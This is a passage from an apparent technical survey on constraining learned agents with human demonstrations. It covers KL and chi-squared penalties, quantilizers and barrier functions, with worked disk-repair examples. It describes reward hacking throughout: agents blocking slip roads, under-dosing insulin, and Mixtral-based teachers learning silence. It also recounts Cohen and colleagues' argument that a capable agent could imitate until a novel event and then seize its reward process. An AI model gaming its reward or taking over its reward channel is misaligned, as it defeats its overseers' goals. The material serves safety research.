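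### Barrier functions from expert runs

A control barrier function assigns every state a number, zero or more where the system is safe, such that some available action always keeps the number from falling below zero. Write B for this number. The usual condition is that some action satisfies

dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If B is a robot's distance from a pillar in metres and α(B) = B, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away and at 10 centimetres per second from 10 centimetres away. At the pillar it may not approach at all. A safety filter can then enforce this condition on the actions that a controller proposes.

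To write a control barrier function by hand, an engineer has to know what the system should avoid. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) infers this from demonstrations by an expert who follows a known controller except where that would be unsafe. The method iteratively learns a constraint from the expert's deviations, uses it to label states from new simulated runs as safe or unsafe, and trains a neural network on those labels to represent the barrier function.

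Qadri and colleagues proved that an ideal version of the constraint-learning loop, given experts whose behaviour varies enough, marks both the failures themselves and every state from which failure is unavoidable, such as a car two metres from a wall at full speed. A barrier function needs exactly this information. But whether a crash is unavoidable depends on the brakes, so a constraint learned from one car could be too lax for another with weaker brakes.

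| Simulated system | Collisions with the learned constraint | Collisions with true safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simple robot | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% |

A slower training procedure reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3%, compared with 66% and 75% for two earlier methods of learning barrier functions from demonstrations. The experts in all four tests were computer controllers, so the results don't show how well the method works when human demonstrators are careless.

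For the simple robot, the learned constraint correctly marked the obstacle as forbidden, but it also marked open space far away where the expert had never gone. Yang and Sibai note that the constraint will be too strict whenever an expert departs from the known controller for reasons other than safety. Their results were also highly sensitive to the threshold that separates safe from unsafe states, which they set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the system. They suggest trying several values and keeping the one that performs best, but the developer needs a way to recognise failures to do this. The mathematical guarantee applies only if the function meets the condition everywhere, which training a network doesn't ensure.

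### Rules that leave no trace

Some rules never affect the demonstrations. Suppose the woman in the field must also keep out of an orchard 50 metres away. No route between the gates shorter than 12 metres goes near it, so her walk is equally consistent with maps that mark the orchard as forbidden and maps that don't.

The technician might have a rule against deleting archived invoices. Deleting them would not make a disk swap any faster, so her repairs look the same with or without the rule. The employer might later reward the agent for freeing disk space. An agent that treats everything as allowed unless proven forbidden would then delete the invoices. An agent that treats everything undemonstrated as forbidden would keep them, but it would also keep the temporary files it should delete.

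Recordings of a well-chosen different task can help where more recordings of the same task won't. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents an algorithm that chooses which demonstrations to request. It represents the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. The algorithm uses this model to pick a start and a goal, obtains a demonstration between them, updates the model and repeats. In simulations and hardware experiments, it recovered constraints more accurately than a method that picked starts and goals at random. In the field, the algorithm could pick two points on opposite sides of the orchard for the woman to walk between. The employer could do something similar by asking the technician to free space on a nearly full disk and recording which files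 she leaves alone.

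## Penalising departure from human behaviour

A developer who can't work out which actions are forbidden can leave them all open and penalise the agent for behaviour that people rarely show. The agent then departs from human behaviour only where the extra reward exceeds the penalty. The developer needs only a base policy from which to measure the departure, not a list of constraints or a theory of what the experts wanted. But a penalty is weaker than a limit, because a large enough reward will outweigh it.

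### Starting point, fading loss or lasting penalty

Demonstrations can enter training in three ways, and only a lasting penalty limits the policy that comes out at the end.

Human demonstrations are often just a starting point. The developer trains the agent to imitate people, then continues with reinforcement learning. DNVI, an agent for the board game Diplomacy, started from networks that imitated human players, then practised against copies of itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that its moves diverged from human play as training went on. The starting point can still matter a good deal. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a language model with 7 billion parameters learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning began. When cheating was filtered out of those examples,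 reward hacking stayed near zero throughout the later training. But the training objective had no term to keep it there, so a more rewarding loophole could have changed the result.

Developers can also keep using the demonstrations during reinforcement learning, by adding a loss for failing to predict what the person did. Roboticists do this mainly because trial and error alone can take a very long time to find any reward. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a 2018 method by Nair and colleagues that ignores a demonstrated action once the robot's own action has a higher estimated value. The human influence therefore fades as the robot improves. A developer could do the same with a language model by mixing human-written answers into its training and gradually reducing their weight. Once the weight reaches zero, the reward alone determines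 the final policy.

Some penalties apply until training ends. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a network to imitate human drivers, froze it, and penalised a simulated car for departing from it throughout reinforcement learning. For language models, *IR$^3$* (2026) describes a way to remove reward hacking by retraining a model on a cleaned-up reward, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original model. This penalty also pulls the retrained model towards any faults the original had.

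### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single state. Write q(a) for the base policy's probability of action a, p(a) for the trained agent's, and r(a) for the reward. The developer maximises

Σ p(a) r(a) − β D(p ‖ q)

where β is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of divergence. The best policy is

p\*(a) = q(a) exp( r(a)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ q(a) exp( r(a)/β )

The new probability of an action is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), and Z just makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove it, solve the formula for the reward:

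r(a) = β ln( p\*(a)/q(a) ) + β ln Z

Put this into the objective, and q cancels out:

β ln Z − β D(p ‖ p\*)

β ln Z does not depend on the agent's policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the objective is highest when p equals p\*. In a task with many steps, r(a) must also include the later rewards and penalties that follow from the action.

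Suppose that at one point in the disk repair, technicians choose among three actions:

- The ordinary procedure, with probability 0.90 and a reward of 1.
- A quicker and equally safe variant, with probability 0.0999 and a reward of 2.
- Restoring last night's backup, with probability 0.0001. As before, this does well on the proxy (a reward of 10) but loses today's orders (a true reward of −10).

The formula gives these policies:

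| Price β | Ordinary | Good | Harmful | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy (people) | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 1.10 |
| 4 | 87.4% | 12.5% | 0.09% | 1.11 |
| 2 | 83.8% | 15.3% | 0.84% | 1.06 |
| 1 | 45.4% | 13.7% | 40.9% | −3.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.98% | −10.0 |

Halving β from 2 to 1 makes the harmful action 49 times as likely, because its odds grow exponentially with 1/β. The harmful action starts at odds of 1 to 9,000 relative to the ordinary one, and the penalised optimum multiplies those odds by exp(9/β), which is about 90 when β is 2 and about 8,100 when β is 1. The good action is less common at β = 1 than at β = 2, because more of the probability goes to the harmful one.

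In this example, no value of β raises the average true reward above about 1.11, hardly better than the technicians' 1.10, because a penalty low enough to make the good action common also makes the harmful one common.

An action with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward. This offers little protection in practice, because neural networks tend to give every action at least a tiny probability, and a large exp(r/β) can offset a very low base probability.

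*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) justifies the penalty on the grounds that neither the reference model nor the proxy reward is perfect. A very high penalty weight, β, means trusting the base policy, and a very low one means trusting the proxy. The paper's method combines models and rewards using weights chosen by how well the result scores against a trusted measure. For mathematics problems, a small set of correct answers can be enough to set the weights. A developer could tune β in the same way, but a disaster that happens once in 10,000 repairs will rarely appear in a small set of examples.

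### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different compromise in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer ranks the actions people might take by expected reward, keeps the best fraction q of them (by probability) and picks one at random, in proportion to how often people choose it. (This q is a single number, unlike the base policy q(a) above.) With q = 1, it imitates people. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser limited to actions people might take.

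With q = 0.1 in the disk repair, the best tenth consists of the harmful action and the good one, whose probabilities add up to 0.1. The agent takes the harmful action with probability 0.001 and the good one with probability 0.999, so its average true reward is 1.99. With the KL penalty, the average true reward never exceeded 1.11.

Discarding the lower 90% of actions makes each remaining action ten times as likely. In general, if a fraction q of actions is kept, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the harm from imitating people, and this holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, the expected harm from a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that of the base distribution, and quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit.

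If a developer wants expected harm to be at most ten times the human level, whichever actions turn out to be harmful, then the agent can't be more than ten times as likely as a human to take any action, since that action might be the only harmful one. Under this cap, the agent maximises its expected score by giving the highest-scoring actions ten times their human probability until the total reaches 1, which makes it a 0.1-quantilizer.

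The guarantee limits harm only relative to the human baseline, so if technicians lose orders in 2% of repairs, a 0.1-quantilizer may lose them in 20%. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. The benefits of a person's risky decisions may outweigh the harms, but a quantilizer can multiply the expected harm without multiplying the benefit.

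Repeated decisions are another weak point. Suppose a technician deletes the old snapshot in 1% of repairs and, independently, pulls the disk before the new snapshot is ready in 1%. Either mistake alone is recoverable, but both together destroy the data, in one repair in 10,000. An agent that quantilizes each decision separately with q = 0.1 could make each mistake 10% of the time and both in one repair in 100. Quantilizing over whole repairs would limit this to one in 1,000, but whole repairs are much harder to rank and sample. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step decision processes with a polynomial-time algorithm. However, it generalises the case where costs at different steps are independent, and here the harm from each mistake depends on whether the agent also makes the other.

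*Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that q is a tempting knob, since turning it seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly all at once. The disk repair shows the pattern:

| Fraction q | Harmful action | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2.08 | 1.88 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 2.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 10.00 | −10.00 |

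A developer who can see only the proxy column would keep lowering q.

*Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself or builds other agents. A related worry is that the agent might hand its work to a maximiser. MIRI's answer is that it won't if such delegation is bizarre under the base distribution, but whether it is bizarre depends on the job. If technicians routinely write optimising scripts, handing the repair to such a script is ordinary behaviour.

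### Carey's test with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing them. He ranked the recorded runs by a deliberately flawed proxy reward and trained a network to imitate only the highest-ranked fraction. For comparison, he trained another network to imitate all the runs and an agent to maximise the proxy.

| Task | Proxy reward | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
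|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley to the finish | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | Forward lean | Leaned over and fell | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Play pinball without trapping the ball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the maximiser on all three tasks, but clearly beat plain imitation on only one. A shortage of data may be part of the reason. The pinball set had 380 runs, so the best tenth contained 38, and a network trained on 38 runs imitates less accurately than one trained on all 380.

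In Carey's theory, whether to expect a benefit depends on the part of the true reward that the proxy leaves out. If there is a limit to how much good that part can do, a quantilizer offers the best worst-case guarantee. If there is no limit to the good or harm it can do, only plain imitation has any guarantee. Suppose the technician's slower repairs take longer because she also checks the backups of neighbouring servers. A proxy that rewards speed ignores those checks, and the fastest tenth of her repairs may be the ones in which she skipped them.

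Pinball was the only task that met the condition for the quantilizer's guarantee, but the clearest success came with the hopping robot. The guarantee assumes an exact quantilizer and an exact base distribution, neither of which Carey had.

### Reward hacking relative to a base policy

A penalty helps only if the proxy is worth optimising. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes this precise with two definitions, both relative to a base policy. A reward function is a proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

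Their example is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars drive among human drivers. The true aim is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, which are correlated in normal driving. But automated cars that maximise average speed learn to block the slip roads, so that motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the slip roads are stuck. Human drivers almost never stop there indefinitely, so the correlation measured on human driving did not reveal this problem.

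The definition excludes reward functions that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also sets a natural threshold, since a developer whose agent does worse than the base policy could have used the base policy instead. By this standard, the KL-penalised agent with β = 2 is already hacking slightly, because its true reward is 1.06 and the technicians' is 1.10.

Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the true reward. Let ΔJ be the agent's gain in true reward over the base policy, ΔJ′ its gain in proxy reward, and σ and σ′ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

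ΔJ/σ ≥ (1/ρ) · ( ΔJ′/σ′ − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) )

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures, scaled so that each adds up to 1:

χ² = Σ μ_agent(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

The developer can't measure the left side but can estimate the right side, given a value for ρ. If the right side is positive, the true reward has risen. To make the right side larger, the developer can maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ′√(1 − ρ²), so a stronger correlation needs a smaller penalty.

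For the disk repair, ρ is about 0.80. The bound guarantees that the 0.1-quantilizer gains at least 0.44 in true reward, and it actually gains 0.89. For the KL-penalised agent with β = 1, the bound allows a loss of up to 5.0, and the actual loss is 4.5.

### Why chi-squared, and why occupancy

KL and chi-squared divergence both compare how often the agent takes an action with how often the base policy takes it. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio over the agent's behaviour, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. An action that the agent takes 4,000 times as often as the base policy therefore counts as about 8.3 in the KL average and 4,000 in the chi-squared average.

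| Policy in the disk repair | Harmful action | KL divergence | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 0.84% | 0.04 nats | 0.7 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 40.9% | 3.1 nats | about 1,670 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 2.3 nats | 9 |

The quantilizer's KL divergence from human behaviour is nearly as large as that of the agent that destroys the day's orders 41% of the time. That agent's chi-squared divergence, however, is nearly 200 times the quantilizer's. KL heavily penalises a harmless switch from the ordinary procedure to the good variant, and penalises making a very rare action common only slightly more.

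With λ set to about 0.19, following the theorem, the best policy takes the good action 98.5% of the time and the harmful one 1.5%. Its average true reward is 1.82. This is far better than any KL penalty achieves in the example, though the policy still takes the harmful action 150 times as often as humans do.

Laidlaw and colleagues also penalise differences in occupancy instead of differences in the action chosen in each state, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, they trained an agent to give insulin with a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of the drug. The agent learned to give slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on each choice is small in this case, but an occupancy penalty is large because the patient now spends most of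 the time in states the base policy seldom reaches.

The occupancy divergence cannot be computed directly for a large task, so a second network is used to estimate it. This network learns to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's, and its output gives the ratio between the two occupancy measures. The training procedure subtracts a penalty proportional to this ratio from the reward, updates the agent and then retrains the second network.

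A developer also has to estimate ρ, which is difficult when harms are rare. A sample of 1,000 human actions has a 90% chance of not including the harmful action. If it is missing, the proxy and the true reward agree on every recorded action, so ρ appears to be 1 and the formula sets the penalty to zero. If losing the day's orders were worth −100 instead of −10, the true value of ρ would be about zero and the theorem would not apply.

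### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in the traffic and glucose simulators, a pandemic simulator, a language model trained on human preferences, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political damage that some decisions cause. The tomato robot gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the plants look watered from there. For the language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

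| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

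Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the base policy in every environment. The usual KL penalty mostly prevented that but improved little on the base policy, except in traffic. The occupancy penalty achieved over 80% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulator. In that simulator, a KL penalty on how often the agent visited each state reached −10.24, a better result than chi-squared or any other penalty.

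For a language model that gives a single reply, occupancy and choice of action are equivalent, and that row therefore compares only chi-squared with KL. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy and choice of action to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, and those agents are now common.

These figures use the best penalty strength for each method. The experimenters could identify it only because they knew the true reward, which a developer doesn't know. The occupancy penalty with chi-squared also did well over a wider range of strengths than the penalties on actions did.

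### Playing Diplomacy with people

When an agent works among people, staying close to human behaviour can itself make an action safer. Driving on the right, for example, is safer than driving on the left only where everyone else drives on the right. An agent that trains only against copies of itself may settle on conventions that work well among the copies but badly with anyone else.

Imitation alone solves this only partly, because imitators tend to be weaker than the people they copy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) adds look-ahead search to an imitator, with a penalty for departing from the imitator's original predictions. The best setting raised the share of strong players' moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% in chess and from 57.8% to 58.5% in Go. Some settings also beat the plain imitator in more than 90%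 of games while still predicting human moves better. Over most of the range of settings, playing strength and similarity to human play increased together, presumably because good players look ahead too.

Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players compete for a map of Europe, and nobody gets far without help from rivals. In the version that Bakhtin and colleagues used, players can't talk, so they have to read each other's intentions from moves. Their agent, Diplodocus, assigns move a a probability proportional to

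exp( (Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ) )

where Q is the expected score, τ is a network that imitates people and κ is a search setting that shrinks as the search goes on. When κ reaches zero, this is the KL-penalised optimum from above, with λ as the price.

Diplodocus uses different penalty weights, λ, for different purposes. When it predicts other players, it draws λ from a range between 0.0001 and 0.1, since some people play more predictably than others. For its own moves after the first turn, it uses 0.0001. At that value, once κ is negligible, an expected gain of a tenth of a percentage point in the final score makes a move about 22,000 times as likely relative to the alternatives. The human anchor therefore matters mainly in training and in predicting the other players, and only lightly restrains the agent's own choice.

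Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game with one AI agent and six humans. The two versions averaged 27% and 26% of the score, where an equal share would be 14.3%, and ranked first and third among players with at least five games. DORA, which had trained from scratch by playing itself, averaged 13% and came 32nd. The Diplodocus averages have margins of error of about four points, too wide to show that the agents beat the best humans. Three expert players who reviewed anonymised games each picked a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

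Against a mixed population of other agents, DNVI, which used human play only as a starting point, scored 15%. DORA scored 13%, and the better version of Diplodocus scored 29%. Some of the gap came from a difference in search method during play. But when all the agents used the same search, DNVI and DORA, which had no lasting penalty for departing from human play, still scored far lower and were far worse at predicting human moves.

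### Driving among people

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained an imitator on 30 minutes of recorded driving. Simulated cars then learned by driving among copies of themselves, with a penalty throughout training for departing from the imitator's behaviour and a reward only for reaching a destination. Cornelisse and Vinitsky then put each trained car into recorded traffic not used in its training.

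The 2026 study by Cornelisse and colleagues used a much faster simulator and 20 billion steps of practice, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The anchor again came from 30 minutes of human driving.

| Test in recorded human traffic | No human data | Penalty for departing from human driving |
|---|---|---|
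| 2024: reached the destination | 67.4% | 76.3% |
| 2024: collided | 27.3% | 14.65% |
| 2024: left the road | 7.0% | 9.25% |
| 2026: collided and was at fault | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 2026: collided, whoever was at fault | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2026: left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The plain imitator in the 2024 study collided about as often as the penalised car, at 14.4%, but reached its destination only 44% of the time. In 2026, a leading imitation method trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of tests, more than twice the rate of the penalised car, which used half an hour of human data. Increasing that to three hours reduced at-fault collisions only slightly further, to 0.6%. Ten minutes was too little, because total collisions rose to 3.9% even though at-fault collisions fell to 1.4%.

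The results of these tests can be hard to interpret because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so they can't brake for it or take advantage of its caution. Cornelisse and colleagues count collisions that are the car's fault separately, because a recorded vehicle will sometimes drive into the back of a car that has slowed down.

The driving studies also measure the penalty in the opposite direction, as D(base ‖ agent). This penalises the agent for no longer doing things people do, but hardly at all for doing something new. In the disk repair with β = 2, it would allow the probability of the harmful action to rise to 78%, compared with 0.8% in the usual direction. That matters less in the 2026 study, where the reward itself penalises collisions and the penalty is meant to teach courteous driving. The formula is unsuitable for a developer who wants to keep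 an agent away from rare, high-scoring disasters.

In both studies, cars with the penalty left the road more often than cars without it. The recordings may be the cause. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had to infer the drivers' steering and acceleration from their positions, and when they replayed the inferred actions, the car left the road more than 12% of the time. The penalised cars left it in only 2% to 4% of comparable tests because the reward favoured staying on the road, but they apparently still copied some of the faults in the inferred actions.

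## Why the penalty can fail to hold the agent back

All these penalties measure how far the agent has moved from a base policy, which is usually a model that imitates people rather than the people themselves. Suppose no technician would ever restore last night's backup during a repair, but the imitator gives that action a probability of 0.0001. An agent that restores the backup even once in a million repairs has an infinite KL divergence from the technicians. Its divergence from the imitator is only ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats, even if it restores the backup every time, and a large enough reward will outweigh that. In the earlier example with three actions, the penalised agent with β = 1 restored the backup 41% of the time. The result is the same whether the base policy's probability of 0.0001 reflects what technicians do or an error in the imitator.

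### How the imitator differs from the human

An imitator can hardly avoid such mistakes. If it has learned from n recorded repairs and none of them included a certain action, it can't tell whether the action's probability is zero or somewhat below 1/n. If it assigns the action a probability of 1/n, the penalty for always taking that action is ln n nats, so ten times as many recordings raise the penalty by only 2.3 nats.

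Imitation training also does little to remove actions that people never take. It minimises D(human ‖ imitator), which rises much more when the imitator leaves out something people do than when it occasionally does something they don't. In the backup example, the added action increases the divergence by only 0.0001 nats. The developer then limits a different quantity, D(agent ‖ imitator). Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that both quantities can be small while D(agent ‖ human) is infinite. This happens even if the agent is identical to the imitator, because it restores the backup once in 10,000 repairs and people never do. That is already harmful, and reinforcement learning can find this rare action and make it common.

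### What the agent can do after something new happens

Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem persists even for an ideal learner. Their imitator considers every computer program that could be producing the human's actions. It gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2^(−L), so simpler programs count for more, and then shifts weight towards the programs that best predicted the recorded actions. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can carry it out exactly.

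The theorem concerns the moment when some event E happens for the first time. For any level of reward v short of the maximum, there is a policy that exceeds it and whose divergence from the imitator, added up over the rest of its life, is at most

Δ ln 2 nats, with Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. U is the reward function, ξ is the probability that the learner gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies by it, which makes the bound looser but still true.) The proof goes like this:

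1. Take any program that might explain how the technicians behave.
2. Write a variant that behaves the same way until E happens and pursues the reward from then on. The variant is at most Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no recording can favour one over the other.
4. When E happens, programs that now pursue the reward therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. An agent that pursues the reward is at most 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator to take any course of action, and its divergence is at most Δ ln 2.

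Suppose E is the first night on which both standby machines fail, and Δ is 100 bits. Until that night, the agent can imitate the technicians closely and leave its whole budget unused. It can then pursue its reward permanently for a total penalty of at most 69 nats, which is less than 0.0001 nats per action over a million further actions.

The theorem is about reward, not harm. Cohen and colleagues assume that when the reward is only a proxy, a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward is probably dangerous. For example, a very capable agent might take control of the process that issues its reward so that it gets the maximum permanently.

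The bound contains no term for the amount of training data. More demonstrations help only because simple events stop being new, so the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest one in your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It grows so slowly because some very large numbers have short descriptions. For example, the agent's billionth action is a new event when it happens, and "billionth" takes hardly more bits to specify than "millionth".

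The theorem's practical importance depends on Δ, which nobody knows for a real system. The term K(vξ) is especially hard to estimate. Choosing v so that vξ is a simple number can make this term small, but may mean accepting less reward. A developer who allows the agent only a few nats over its lifetime may also stay below the bound, though such an agent can't improve much on the imitator.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence can be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Under this limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the human. Chi-squared divergence penalises making rare actions more likely much more heavily than KL does.

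### The teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which is trained only to predict text. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A second model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral also served as the base policy.

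A fixed penalty per token (a word or part of a word) didn't work well. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. The researchers therefore built the agent so that its total divergence over a 256-token conversation couldn't exceed a set budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

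The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. The agents used most of their allowed nats on the first few empty lines. Further silence used almost none, because Mixtral predicts that a run of blank lines will continue. The agents allowed 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more turns. Those allowed 10 nats couldn't stay silent throughout without exceeding their limit, so they were silent only part of the time.

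GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts in pairs. It chose agents with a 20-nat budget over plain Mixtral in 11.3% of comparisons, and agents with a 10-nat budget over plain Mixtral in 15.3%. It chose the 20-nat agents over the 10-nat agents in only 17.7%.

With 10 nats, an agent can always do what the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They did not measure this, but if they are right, the agents were further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it. Mixtral also learned from all kinds of text, including forms and templates in which blank lines follow blank lines, so some of the agents' silence may reflect real data.

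Doubling the length of the conversations while keeping the budgets the same lowered the average divergence per token but didn't make the agents more human-like. Empty lines were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A developer should therefore monitor the total divergence over a whole task, because a small figure per token can hide a complete change of behaviour near the start.

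The experiment supports only part of the theory. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both Mixtral and their training were too weak to test the theorem directly. They confirmed that an agent can, with only a small penalty, steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show, but not that policies with nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple, because silence would have been simple however much reward it earned. The experiment also produced a poor teacher rather than a catastrophe. As a remedy, they propose a more cautious imitator that asks for help when unsure, though nobody has yet found a practical way to build one.

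### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

A penalty can fail even if the base policy copies people perfectly, because the proxy reward may contain rare but enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true usefulness of what the agent does and X is the error. Whether a KL penalty helps depends on how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

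A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Financial returns are a familiar example. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward under the base policy is heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a divergence as close to zero as you like. Such a policy can be built by making rewards above some very high t occur with probability c/t. This adds at least about c to the average, and the agent has to reach those rewards less often as t grows.

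For example, suppose that under the base policy the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (for t of 1 or more), and let c be 10:

| Reward level t | Probability under the base policy | Probability for the agent | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 nats |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 nats |

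In the last row the agent behaves exactly like people in all but one case in a million, so it is hardly more useful than they are, yet its average score has risen by 15 points. By choosing a larger c, it could gain any number of points in the same way. (Chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 in the first row and keeps rising.)

This trick doesn't work when the errors have light tails. If the probability of large errors falls exponentially, with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 15 points requires a KL divergence of at least about 12 nats. The minimum rises to 112.5 nats for normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. In general, when tails are light, a limit on KL divergence also limits the gain in reward, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

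If the tails are light, the error is independent of the true usefulness and there is no ceiling on usefulness, then relaxing the penalty makes the agent more and more useful. Independence is a strong condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which usefulness follows a standard normal distribution and only replies of middling usefulness, between −1 and 1, are scored with errors. The errors average zero and have light tails. But the very highest scores nearly all go to middling replies that had a lucky error, so selecting for ever higher scores never raises usefulness above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the middling replies the better ones need less luck, which pushes the average towards 1.)

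To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks trained to predict which replies people will prefer. Each model scored 30,000 random strings of tokens, and the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous.

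Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for inputs that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. The search therefore found no exploit that would raise the score much with little divergence. But it covered only a tiny fraction of more than 10^2000 possible inputs, and two open reward models from before 2025 are weak evidence about later ones.

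Even where such a policy exists, training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalty will more often produce a large divergence than a near-zero one. They are more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to keep the divergence at a fixed target, because an agent can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme.

A developer can avoid heavy tails by capping the reward, but the cap can misrepresent the goal. If a stock-trading agent's reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, the agent has no reason to prefer a loss at that limit to one ten times larger.

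### A limit on how much, not in which direction

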